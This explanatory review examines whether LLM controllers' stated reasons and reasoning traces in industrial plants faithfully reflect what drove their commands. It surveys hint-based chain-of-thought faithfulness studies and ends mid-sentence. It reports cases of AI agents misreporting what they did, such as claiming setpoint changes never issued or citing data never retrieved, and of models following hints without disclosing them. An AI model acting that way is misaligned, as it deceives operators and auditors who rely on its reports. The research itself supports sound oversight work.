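# Transparency and auditing of LLM decisions in industrial control

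## Industrial control, language models and what counts as an explanation

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of physical processes, such as holding a reactor at its working temperature or an office at 22 °C. Most of it runs on simple algorithms that an engineer can work through by hand. In the past few years, researchers have also tried using large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. An LLM controller is a language model whose output sets or changes commands to physical equipment, either directly or through the target values that simpler controllers follow. It can also print a short justification for each command, called its stated reason.

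Operators have good reason to want explanations of control decisions. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of LLMs in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They name lack of trust as one of the barriers that keep advanced control out of ordinary buildings, because operators cannot interpret or override a black box, and they see natural language as part of the solution. But a natural-language explanation helps only if it describes what produced the command, and a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it is accurate.

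### The layers of a plant

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, describes plants in terms of control loops. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value), and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs one machine or part of a process. A refinery or power station connects many controllers through a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to the field controllers and collects data from them. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints and parameters, and a database called the plant historian records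 sensor values, commands and alarms over time.

Hazardous plants, typically chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, have one more layer, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers often keep it fully independent so that a failure of the control system cannot disable it, though some newer designs let the two systems exchange data.

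NIST runs a laboratory version of a large building's cooling plant. *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory* (Pertzborn and Veronica, 2021) documents its controllers down to individual parameters. Chillers cool a liquid, pumps carry it to cooling coils, and fans blow air across the coils and on to the rooms. A local control loop runs every 10 seconds, measuring the temperature of the air leaving a coil and adjusting the valve that feeds the coil.

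The setpoint for the chilled liquid changes more slowly. In automatic mode, a supervisory controller averages the positions of two coil valves over about three minutes. If either valve has been wide open, the rooms need more cooling, so the controller lowers the setpoint by 0.28 °C. If both have been nearly closed, it raises the setpoint by the same amount. The setpoint stays between 4.4 and 21.1 °C.

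Switching chillers takes even longer. The building load must stay above 25 kW for more than 100 seconds before the plant begins to switch from its first chiller to its second. The second then runs at 17% of capacity for three minutes, so the first keeps running throughout the four-and-a-half-minute transition.

These loops act on one another. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes what happens when a room warms up. A damper opens to admit more cool air, the pressure in the duct falls and the fan speeds up. The extra airflow leaves the coil warmer, so the coil valve opens further and the chiller works harder until, at some load, another chiller must start. The setpoint that eventually changes is several loops away from the room that warmed up, which is one reason a setpoint change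 can be hard to explain even in a plant with no AI.

LLMs are mostly used at the supervisory layer, where Pertzborn and Veronica also put their experimental software agents, while conventional loops control the valves. Speed is part of the reason. Neubauer and colleagues cite a chiller-control system that needs about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for chiller sequencing but too slow for sub-second loops. Speed is not the only reason, since two seconds would fit inside the laboratory's ten-second valve loop. Holding one temperature at one target is a well-posed numerical task that a conventional loop performs verifiably and with little computation. Supervisory choices can depend on weather, electricity prices, occupancy and maintenance notes, and some of this information arrives as text. Even at the supervisory layer, the work is at an early stage, and the review found no study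 reporting sustained operational deployment.

### How a language model turns text into text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the high scores dominate. A decoder picks one token, often by a pseudo-random draw, and appends it to the text. The computation then runs again on the longer text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) also describes the next step, in which surrounding software parses the finished text into an action. If one run produces a "6" where another produced a "7", the equipment therefore receives a different setpoint.

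Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the decoder then always takes the highest-scoring token. Outputs can still vary between runs, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes of commercial model services. The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), servers that process several requests together add numbers in an order that depends on the batch, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is chosen. Everything after that token may then differ too. Hydari and Iqbal also identify sources of variation outside the model, such as live data that has changed since the last call. Exact repetition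 requires the same weights, input, decoding procedure, random state and numerical environment, and a customer of a hosted model does not control all of these.

### What an engineer can read in a controller

The standard local controller is the PID loop, short for proportional, integral and derivative. With $e$ for the error, meaning the gap between measurement and setpoint, its command is

$$u = K_p\,e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

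In the NIST laboratory's supply-air loop, $K_p$ is 3, $K_I$ is 0.015 and $K_d$ is zero, and the software divides the temperature gap by the 22 °C span of permitted setpoints. If the air has been 2 °C too warm for one minute, starting from a cleared integral, the error is 2/22, or about 0.09. The proportional term contributes 0.27 and the integral term 0.08, so the command is 35% of its range, which on this valve is a signal of about 3.6 volts. An engineer who finds 3.6 volts in the log can break it down into those two contributions. This explanation is the computation itself, so nobody needs to test whether it describes the controller accurately.

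However, control logic that is readable in principle may still be unclear to the operator on shift. *Chilled water plant optimization strategies can be deployed through traditional programmed sequence*, a trade-magazine article in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, reports that conventional supervisory logic is often hidden in code, so operators struggle to see why setpoints are changing and which zones are responsible. It suggests a modest fix, a screen that shows every chilled-water valve position and lets the operator include each valve in the logic or exclude it.

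A model predictive controller searches for its command. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, give the general form. A model of the plant, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, predicts the next state from the current state and action, leaving disturbances aside. The controller looks for the sequence of actions over a horizon of $H$ steps with the lowest total cost:

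$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}} C(s_t,\dots,s_{t+H};\; a_t,\dots,a_{t+H})$$

The controller carries out part of the sequence, then solves the problem again from the new state. The cost function typically combines distance from the goal with a penalty on aggressive action. An engineer can read the model and the cost function but usually cannot infer the command directly from them, because it results from optimising over everything at once. The engineer can, however, run a rejected plan through the same cost function. If the controller kept a second chiller off, the engineer can see how much starting it would have raised the cost, and can check the prediction behind that figure, which may be wrong.

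A neural-network policy maps measurements to actions through a large set of numerical weights, which a training process has adjusted, often by trial and error against a reward. An engineer can print out every weight and still find no line that corresponds to "open the valve when the air is warm". The practical way to examine the policy is from outside, by changing one input, holding the others fixed, and observing how the command changes. Controllers like this, whose decision rule nobody can read from the code or parameters, are called opaque controllers.

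An LLM controller is opaque like other neural network controllers, and its network is usually far larger. The same weights produce both the command and the stated reason, and the reason does not make those weights easier to interpret. A stated reason resembles a comment in a computer program, which may or may not describe the code accurately and does not affect how the program runs. Unlike a comment, however, a reason written before the command can shape the action as well as describe it, because the model computes the command from input that includes that text.

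### Faithful, plausible and correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. For a controller, a faithful explanation names the factors that drove the action. A third property is factual correctness, which means that the explanation's statements about the plant are true.

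Suppose an LLM controller lowers the chilled-water setpoint by 0.3 °C, and repeated trials have shown that the only input responsible was a broken outdoor sensor reading 61 °C. When that reading is replaced with the real temperature, 24 °C, the controller leaves the setpoint unchanged. Meanwhile, the coil valves are half open, the conference rooms filled up at nine, and a condenser pump is running at its constant 60 Hz. The model might print any of the following four reasons for its decision.

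| Stated reason | Faithful | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outdoor air is at 61 °C | yes | no | no |
| Both coil valves have been fully open for ten minutes | no | yes | no |
| The condenser pump is running at 60 Hz | no | no | yes |
| The conference rooms filled up at nine, so cooling load is rising | no | yes | yes |

The reason about the conference rooms is the troublesome one because it would match the data in the plant historian and an experienced operator would accept it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes the general case, in which a plausible and objectively correct explanation is still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. Here the model relied on a broken sensor, which will keep moving the setpoint after the rooms have emptied.

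Expert review does not show whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. They can only judge whether the explanation is plausible. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Likewise, if bad approvals fell after a control room introduced stated reasons, that would not show that the reasons were faithful.

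Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful everywhere, because any explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary across models, tasks and regions of the input. This is useful for a plant, where a model's reasons might track its decisions well during ordinary load changes but badly when a sensor fails. An average over both would hide the poor result for sensor failures, which is the one that matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, calls it an open validation problem because researchers can test it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

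### Four uses of an explanation

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on its purpose. For example, an operator approving a setpoint change, with perhaps three minutes before the next one, needs to know whether the command is acceptable in the plant's current state. The useful evidence for this is current readings, the command's likely effect and the limits it must respect. A correct reason can help by pointing the operator to the right readings, even if it is not what drove the model. The danger is that the operator may approve the command because the reason is convincing, without checking the command itself.

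An engineer looking for a fault needs to know what will go wrong next time, even if this command was harmless. In the example above, an engineer who believed the reason about conference rooms would miss the broken sensor. Faithfulness matters a great deal here, but the engineer has time to test a stated reason as a hypothesis. The engineer can change the suspected input, run the model several times and see whether the command changes, so a wrong reason wastes some hours.

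An incident investigation has to explain a single past event, so the evidence must come from records made at the time: the exact input the model received, the model version and settings, the full output, and the command that reached the equipment. Sensor histories alone are not enough, and a rerun may produce a different command for the reasons given earlier. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who believes that an explanation reflects how a model predicted reoffending, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. An accident inquiry is in much the same position, because blame and liability may depend on the explanation it accepts.

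A safety claim covers future operation, including under rare conditions, so one faithful explanation of one good decision does almost nothing to support it. If the claim relies on the model's stated reasons, for instance because operators are supposed to catch bad commands by reading them, the evidence must show how often those reasons are faithful under each relevant condition, including sensor faults, and how often operators catch bad commands. If the claim relies instead on fixed limits that hold whatever the model outputs, the evidence must concern those limits, and the claim is no weaker if the stated reasons are made up.

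## How an LLM controller produces an action and a stated reason

### One control cycle

*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early LLM controller that ran a small production system with conveyors, storage shelves and a robot arm. Each cycle starts with ordinary software, which monitors the plant's signals and writes a timestamped sentence into a log when one changes. For example, when a bit flips from 0 to 1, the software might write that a carrier has reached a conveyor. Engineers decide in advance which changes produce a sentence and how it is worded, and a change that produces no sentence cannot affect the model's decision.

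The software then joins the latest log entries to a fixed prompt. The prompt describes the model's role, the sensors and actuators, the functions it may call and the procedures it should follow. The model answers in JSON, a text format with named fields. In one of the study's examples, the changing part of the input and the resulting output are as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: task | Retrieve a white plastic cylinder from the storage station |
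| Input: latest event | Sensor BG56 detects a carrier at the infeed of conveyor C1 |
| Output: `reason` field | "Carrier detected at entrance, initiate transport to pick and place point" |
| Output: `command` field | `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)` |

A parser, a short program that reads structured text, extracts the function call from the command field. The conveyor receives the call but not the reason field, and runs forward for 13 seconds. The call and the next sensor readings go into the log, and the longer log becomes the input for the next decision.

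Newer controllers often add a reasoning trace before the structured output, where the model can compare options and revise a candidate command. Many also check the command more strictly. The controller in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) uses a parser that confirms all seven actuator values are present and numeric, then clips each one to its permitted range. If the model outputs a value outside that range, the equipment receives the nearest permitted value instead.

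In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a controller for a simulated five-zone building, the software can replace the model's decision. Every 15 minutes the model plans heating and cooling setpoints for the next 75 minutes, and the software applies only the first 15 minutes of the plan. If the plan is malformed or breaks a constraint, a rule-based controller takes over without asking the model to try again. Any reason attached to the rejected plan then explains an action that was never taken, so an investigator needs to know which controller acted. ThermoLLM records this for every interval.

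### Which text could have influenced the command

Most language models generate text from left to right, so a stated reason can influence a command only if the model writes it first. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the reason and $c$ the command. When the reason comes first, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(r,c \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, r)$$

When the command comes first, it is

$$p(c,r \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, c)$$

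In the second case, the command's probability does not depend on $r$. This argument does not apply to diffusion language models, which can fill in parts of a text in a different order. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) examines how their output order can differ from their reasoning order.

For left-to-right models, the common designs compare as follows:

| Design | Explanatory text that could have influenced the command | Explanatory text that could not |
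|---|---|---|
| Reason, then command | The stated reason, and any trace before it | Anything written later |
| Command, then reason | A trace, if the model wrote one first | The stated reason |
| Full trace logged | The trace, which staff can read | Anything written later |
| Only a provider's summary visible | The hidden trace | The summary |
| After-action report | Whatever the model wrote before the command | The report |
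| Second model explains a separate controller | None | The whole explanation |

A reason that the model writes after the command can still be accurate, because the model has the same readings and instructions available and may name the ones that mattered. But the written reason cannot have helped produce the command, because the command came first.

Xia and colleagues put the reason first partly to imitate ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions. They also wanted a reason that evaluators could compare with a reference answer, and extra text for training. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes how, in the opposite order, the model commits to an answer before generating the reasoning that might have informed it.

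*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) measured how a model performs when it cannot reason in text. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, solved about 60% of hard mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning. When the researchers forced it to answer through a function call, it produced only the call's arguments, and its accuracy fell to 10%. A controller that outputs only a command cannot give an unfaithful reason, but it may choose worse commands when a decision requires several steps of reasoning. Starting a conveyor because a carrier has arrived probably requires only one step.

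Access to a reasoning model's trace depends on who runs the model. Shioda and colleagues could log the full trace of an open-weight model on their own computers, but the hosted GPT-5 service gave them only a summary. A summary is new text based on the trace, and it may omit the sentence that changed the command. Shioda and colleagues also note that the reasoning text has "no control authority", which is true in the sense that the software passes only the checked numbers to the equipment. But the model generates those numbers after the reasoning, so the text can still affect them.

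In Xia and colleagues' system, a separate summarization agent reads the event log and writes an after-action report for the user. The user can check the reported events against the same log, but the agent's explanation of why the controller acted is a reconstruction unless the log also contains the reasons given at the time. A report, or a reason the model wrote after an earlier command, can influence later commands if the software adds it to the next prompt.

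### When a language model explains another controller

Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Explanation and Guidance Evaluation* presents explanations that an LLM wrote for a separate controller's decisions. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes that controller, a neural network with about 9,600 parameters that cools cabinets in a simulated supercomputer. It reads the temperature and heat load of each group of servers, then sets how the coolant divides among the groups, how warm the coolant is and how hard the pump works. The researchers trained it by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward that depends only on server temperatures. The LLM writes its explanations from the readings and commands, without access to the network's internal calculations.

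In one example, the three server groups were at about 42, 41 and 38 °C. The third group was the coolest and had the lowest heat load, yet the controller sent it the most coolant, 41% of the flow. It set the coolant temperature to 40.95 °C. The LLM explained the warm coolant as a way to save energy and the uneven split as "targeting demand". Neither explanation is sound, because the controller's reward has no energy term and the group that received the most coolant had the lowest demand. The LLM also described the temperatures as tolerable, although two were above 40 °C, the upper limit of the ideal range in LC-Opt's tests. A human expert accepted the explanation for the coolant temperature and objected only that the LLM had not explained the split.

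The controller's design rules out another explanation. The controller had set an unusually high pump pressure while the servers were cool. The LLM suggested that the controller was responding to a condition elsewhere in the data centre, "not visible in this local state". The controller reads only the local state, so it could not have responded to such a condition. The expert called the suggestion insightful and plausible.

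Two further explanations imply opposite relationships between pressure and cooling, yet the expert endorsed both. In the first, the LLM described a normalised pressure setting of −2.185 as aggressive cooling and recommended raising it to save energy. In a later case, it described a setting of +1.869 as aggressive cooling and recommended lowering it, also to save energy.

Naug and colleagues asked annotators to judge "faithfulness", meaning whether an explanation agrees with the readings and the action. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this tests plausibility, and a capable LLM can pass it without any information about how the controller works. The LLM may still be useful as a second opinion. When the servers were nearly idle and the controller chose an extremely low coolant temperature, the LLM recommended overriding it, and the expert agreed. An engineer can assess that advice from the plant's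 state without knowing why the controller chose that temperature.

### Why coming first does not prove influence

When the model writes the reason $r$ before the command $c$, the command's probability is $p(c \mid x, r)$, where $x$ is the input. The reason affects the command only if this probability changes with $r$. It may not change, because the model can still use all of $x$ and might choose the same command after any reason it was likely to write.

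Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether models make decisions before they begin to reason. The decision was whether to call an outside software function, which is how many LLM controllers issue commands. For each of two small reasoning models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) from just before the first word of reasoning. The classifier predicted the eventual choice with a score above 0.9 on both models and both test sets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

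Prediction alone is weak evidence, since some requests may make the right choice obvious from the start. So the researchers also changed the model's activations to push it towards or away from a function call. In one case, the user asked for a children's song, but the only available function set the volume. Normally the model replied that it could not play music. With the push, it reasoned that the user must want the volume function and set the volume to 100. This reasoning came before the action and read like deliberation, but it did not mention the push that had changed the outcome. The push may still have acted partly through the reasoning, because the researchers kept applying it while the model was reasoning.

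In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a model that decides whether to intervene seems to have formed its decision during the reasoning. Before the reasoning began, the model's activations revealed little more about the decision than the input text did. By the end, a classifier could identify the decision from the activations with a score of 0.976. In a version that answered without reasoning, a classifier could already do this at the start, with a score of 0.997.

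Reversing the order of reason and answer is a simple way to look for such effects. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about images. The order could change LLaVA's answers much more than another model's. Even for LLaVA, this shows only that the order mattered, not which statement in the reason made the difference. How much a reason influences the command therefore has to be tested for each model and task.

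### How the reason and the action can separate

The most common problem is that the stated reason leaves out a factor behind the action. In the conveyor example, the carrier's arrival explains why the model started the conveyor, but not why it ran for 13 seconds. That duration may have come from the operating procedures in the prompt. If someone changed those procedures, an operator who had read only the stated reason would not expect the conveyor to behave differently.

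A model may also justify a choice it has already made, as in the volume example. This is harder to notice than an omission because the stated reason can account for every part of the command.

Sometimes the command contradicts the reason. A building controller might write that the cooling load is rising and then raise the chilled-water setpoint, which reduces cooling. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning* reports a comparable failure in LLaVA. After further training, the model chose the correct answer, but parts of its explanation still did not match that answer. Contradiction is probably the easiest of these failures to catch automatically, since software can compare the direction of a setpoint change with the direction the reason implies.

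An LLM's stated reason can also contain wrong physics. In one of Naug and colleagues' examples, the LLM wrote that the controller had raised the coolant temperature "to handle heat stress", although warmer coolant removes less heat. The LLM was explaining another controller's action, so its mistake could not have caused that action. If an LLM controller made the same mistake before choosing its own setpoint, the stated reason might faithfully describe why it acted, and the engineer would need to fix the faulty belief. An LLM can also misstate the readings. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), a small model wrote that the temperature was above the setpoint when the two were equal.

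Finally, the model may misreport what it did. In one run in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), an LLM agent reported making five setpoint changes over more than three hours in which it issued no commands. The model may also misreport the evidence behind a command. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) describes a greenhouse controller that cited historical data it had never retrieved. An auditor can't detect either error from the model's text alone, but can by checking the text against a log of commands and database queries.

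### The claim that LLM controllers are explainable

In *Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line*, Waseem, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) give LLM controllers' ability to explain their decisions as one reason to use them. They used GPT-4 to assign mobile robots to machines in a simulated production line, where each part passes through every machine in turn. They compared it with simple scheduling rules and with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, repeating each eight-hour simulated run 25 times.

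On a line with two machines and one robot, GPT-4 and the trained controller both produced about 45 parts, compared with about 25 under the simple rules. On a line with four machines, two robots and random breakdowns, the trained controllers did best, averaging 89 parts, followed by GPT-4 and then the simple rules. Waseem and colleagues give explainability as the first reason to choose the LLM even though reinforcement learning performs better. They also argue that staff can adapt the LLM by editing its prompt, and that it needs no training on the line, whereas their reinforcement-learning controllers took about two days to train.

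The experiment measured only how many parts the line produced. The study includes one example of an action with an explanation, but it does not test whether the explanation was faithful, factually correct or helpful to an operator. The prompt published for the four-machine line did not request a reason and told GPT-4 to output the two robot assignments "without additional details". The study therefore does not show whether asking for reasons would have changed the assignments or the number of parts produced.

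The prompt also specified much of how GPT-4 should assign robots to machines. It listed the conditions under which a robot could load a machine and ranked the machines from last to first, so that a robot should serve machine 4 before machine 3 whenever both were available. An engineer could write the same rules as a short conventional program, and anyone who could read the program would know why it made each assignment. If GPT-4 always followed the rules, they explain its decisions better than any reason it could generate, but an explanation that cited them would be wrong whenever it did not. The study mentions occasional formatting errors but does not report how often the assignments matched the rules.

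Xia and colleagues asked people to rate the plausibility of the stated reasons from 1 to 5 across 100 test cases. GPT-4o chose the reference command in 81% of cases, and its reasons scored 4.7 on average. For unexpected events, which the procedures in the prompt did not cover, only 41% of its commands were correct. Its reasons for those events still scored 4.0, so a plausible reason was a poor guide to whether the command was correct.

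Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes an error by an LLM controller. A conveyor had failed to move, and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds, explaining that this might clear a jam. The explanation received 3 out of 5 for plausibility. The stated reason may well have driven the command, but a plausibility rating cannot show whether it did.

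After further training on the study's own examples, GPT-4o chose every command correctly and its reasons scored a perfect 5.0. However, the training examples included reference reasons as well as reference commands, so the model had learned to write the kind of reason the evaluators were looking for. This would raise its score whether or not the reasons affected its commands.

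## What experiments on language models show about their stated reasoning

The ratings that Xia and colleagues collected show how convincing an LLM controller's reasons are. To test whether a reason is faithful, researchers have to change something and see whether the action changes. So far they have mostly done this with models that answer exam questions. Engineers sometimes treat a model's stated reasoning as an explanation before such tests have been done. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 17 of 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used chain of thought (CoT, another name for a reasoning trace) also presented it as a way to interpret the model.

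### The hint experiment

In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt, for example by arranging worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The bias changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it, as *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes. In another 2023 study, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead, by cutting it short, adding mistakes, rephrasing it or replacing it with filler. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models in the same family, so a larger model is not necessarily more faithful to its stated reasoning.

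Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed the biased prompt into a standard test with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours (C), or a data tag that lists (C) as the correct answer.
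3. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the researcher counts the hint as the cause. All other runs drop out.
4. A second language model reads the reasoning from the hinted run and judges whether it openly relies on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-driven answers for which the model's reasoning trace mentions the hint. Researchers identify these answers with a counterfactual test, in which they change one input, run the model again and see whether the output changes. This lets them know one factor that drove the answer. However, they check the trace only for that factor, and a trace that mentions the hint may misdescribe everything else.

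Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's 41,832 runs produced 10,276 answers that followed the hint, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained very little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged it 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a statement that the model had chosen the same option before. That last hint is probably the closest to industrial control, because an LLM controller's prompt often includes a log of its earlier commands.

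The absolute rates vary between studies and judging methods. For DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 74.8% where Chen and colleagues had measured 39%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. For the professor hint, a method that first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" gave 97.3%, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor gave 53.9%. Comparisons between hints or models within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

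The effect persists in newer models. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports tests on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. An automated system at Redwood Research ran the tests under human direction. Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used such hints, but every model in the study still followed some of them. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned doing so, though the researchers could judge these models only by summaries of their reasoning.

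All thirty models also acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. Young cites a more extreme case, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this carries over to control, a model that copies yesterday's setpoint would be least likely to mention doing so on the many days when that setpoint is still right, so the shortcut would not appear in the log until it caused trouble.

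Researchers disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a trace can leave out the hint and still report other reasoning that the model used. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how this could happen, with a hint influencing small choices along the way while each step of the text still looks sound. This is a fair defence of the rest of the trace, but an engineer relying on the trace to find a fault would still miss a broken sensor that it left out, whether the trace is unfaithful or only incomplete.

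### What the operator gets to read

An operator usually sees a short stated reason, while the longer reasoning trace stays in a log or with the model's provider. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted option. Words connected with the hint appeared in both the trace and the final answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and almost never only in the answer. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used such words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

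The true gap may be smaller. Young's keywords included everyday words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words than in a short answer. Young also told the models to select an option without asking what had influenced them, whereas a controller's prompt can include that question. Even so, anyone who reads only the short answer is likely to miss influences that appear in the trace.

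The way information reaches the model also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that the model had apparently called. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a series of emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

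All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when the information was raw. Instructions did not reliably fix this. Asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool on seven of the 15, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

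Plant data usually reaches an LLM controller as raw values from a tool or database, which is the less favourable form on both counts. The comparison isn't exact, because a model may have learned not to mention a user's politics and has no similar reason to leave out a temperature. But the result suggests that hints typed into the operator's message aren't enough on their own to test a controller's stated reasons.

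### When the reasoning changes the answer

Hint experiments test what a trace leaves out, while other experiments test whether the text it contains affects the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of runs in which it followed the error.

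| Model | School arithmetic | Exam knowledge | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the written steps mattered more on tasks that were harder for the model. When the researchers changed numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic, Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time. DeepSeek's model, which was trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, followed errors much less often. Errors early in the reasoning had a larger effect than later ones.

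These are small models, and human readers who checked a random sample of Gemma's puzzle results put the rate of followed errors at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The readers still found more followed errors on hard tasks than on easy ones. Jia and Mu also caution that a model that ignores an inserted error may originally have written an accurate account of its reasoning, because their test measures only whether the text affects the answer.

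Another test is to delete part of a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models, removing one sentence at a time. This changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer to medical questions less than 2% of the time. Writing out its reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics by 94 percentage points, yet removing any single sentence changed only about 1% of its answers.

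A low score in this test does not mean that the reasoning was useless, because Kimi clearly needed to write something and may have been able to restore the missing sentence from the others. The test is more informative when researchers vary the task. Removing a sentence from Claude's reasoning changed its answer 3% of the time when a review contained one clear clue to its sentiment, and 35% of the time when the clues conflicted. A controller's reasoning might similarly matter more when two sensors in a plant disagree, but this would need to be tested.

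A simpler check is to ask the model for its answer immediately, without written reasoning. Mehta (2026) did this with 100 school mathematics problems in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* The immediate answer differed from the reasoned one in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the remaining cases, the model could reach the same answer without writing anything first. This fits Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that a model's internal activations can reveal its choice of action before the reasoning starts.

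Mehta's percentages may be unreliable. Claude's score rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta sampled five reasoned answers per problem instead of one. Mehta scored each sample separately, and drawing more samples should not change how the model produces each one, so the increase probably comes from the measurement, such as how the software extracted the answers.

### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

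Reviewers often read a trace and point to the step where the model "decided". Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared such judgments with a measurement. They cut a trace after each step, had the model complete it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The effect of step $t$ is

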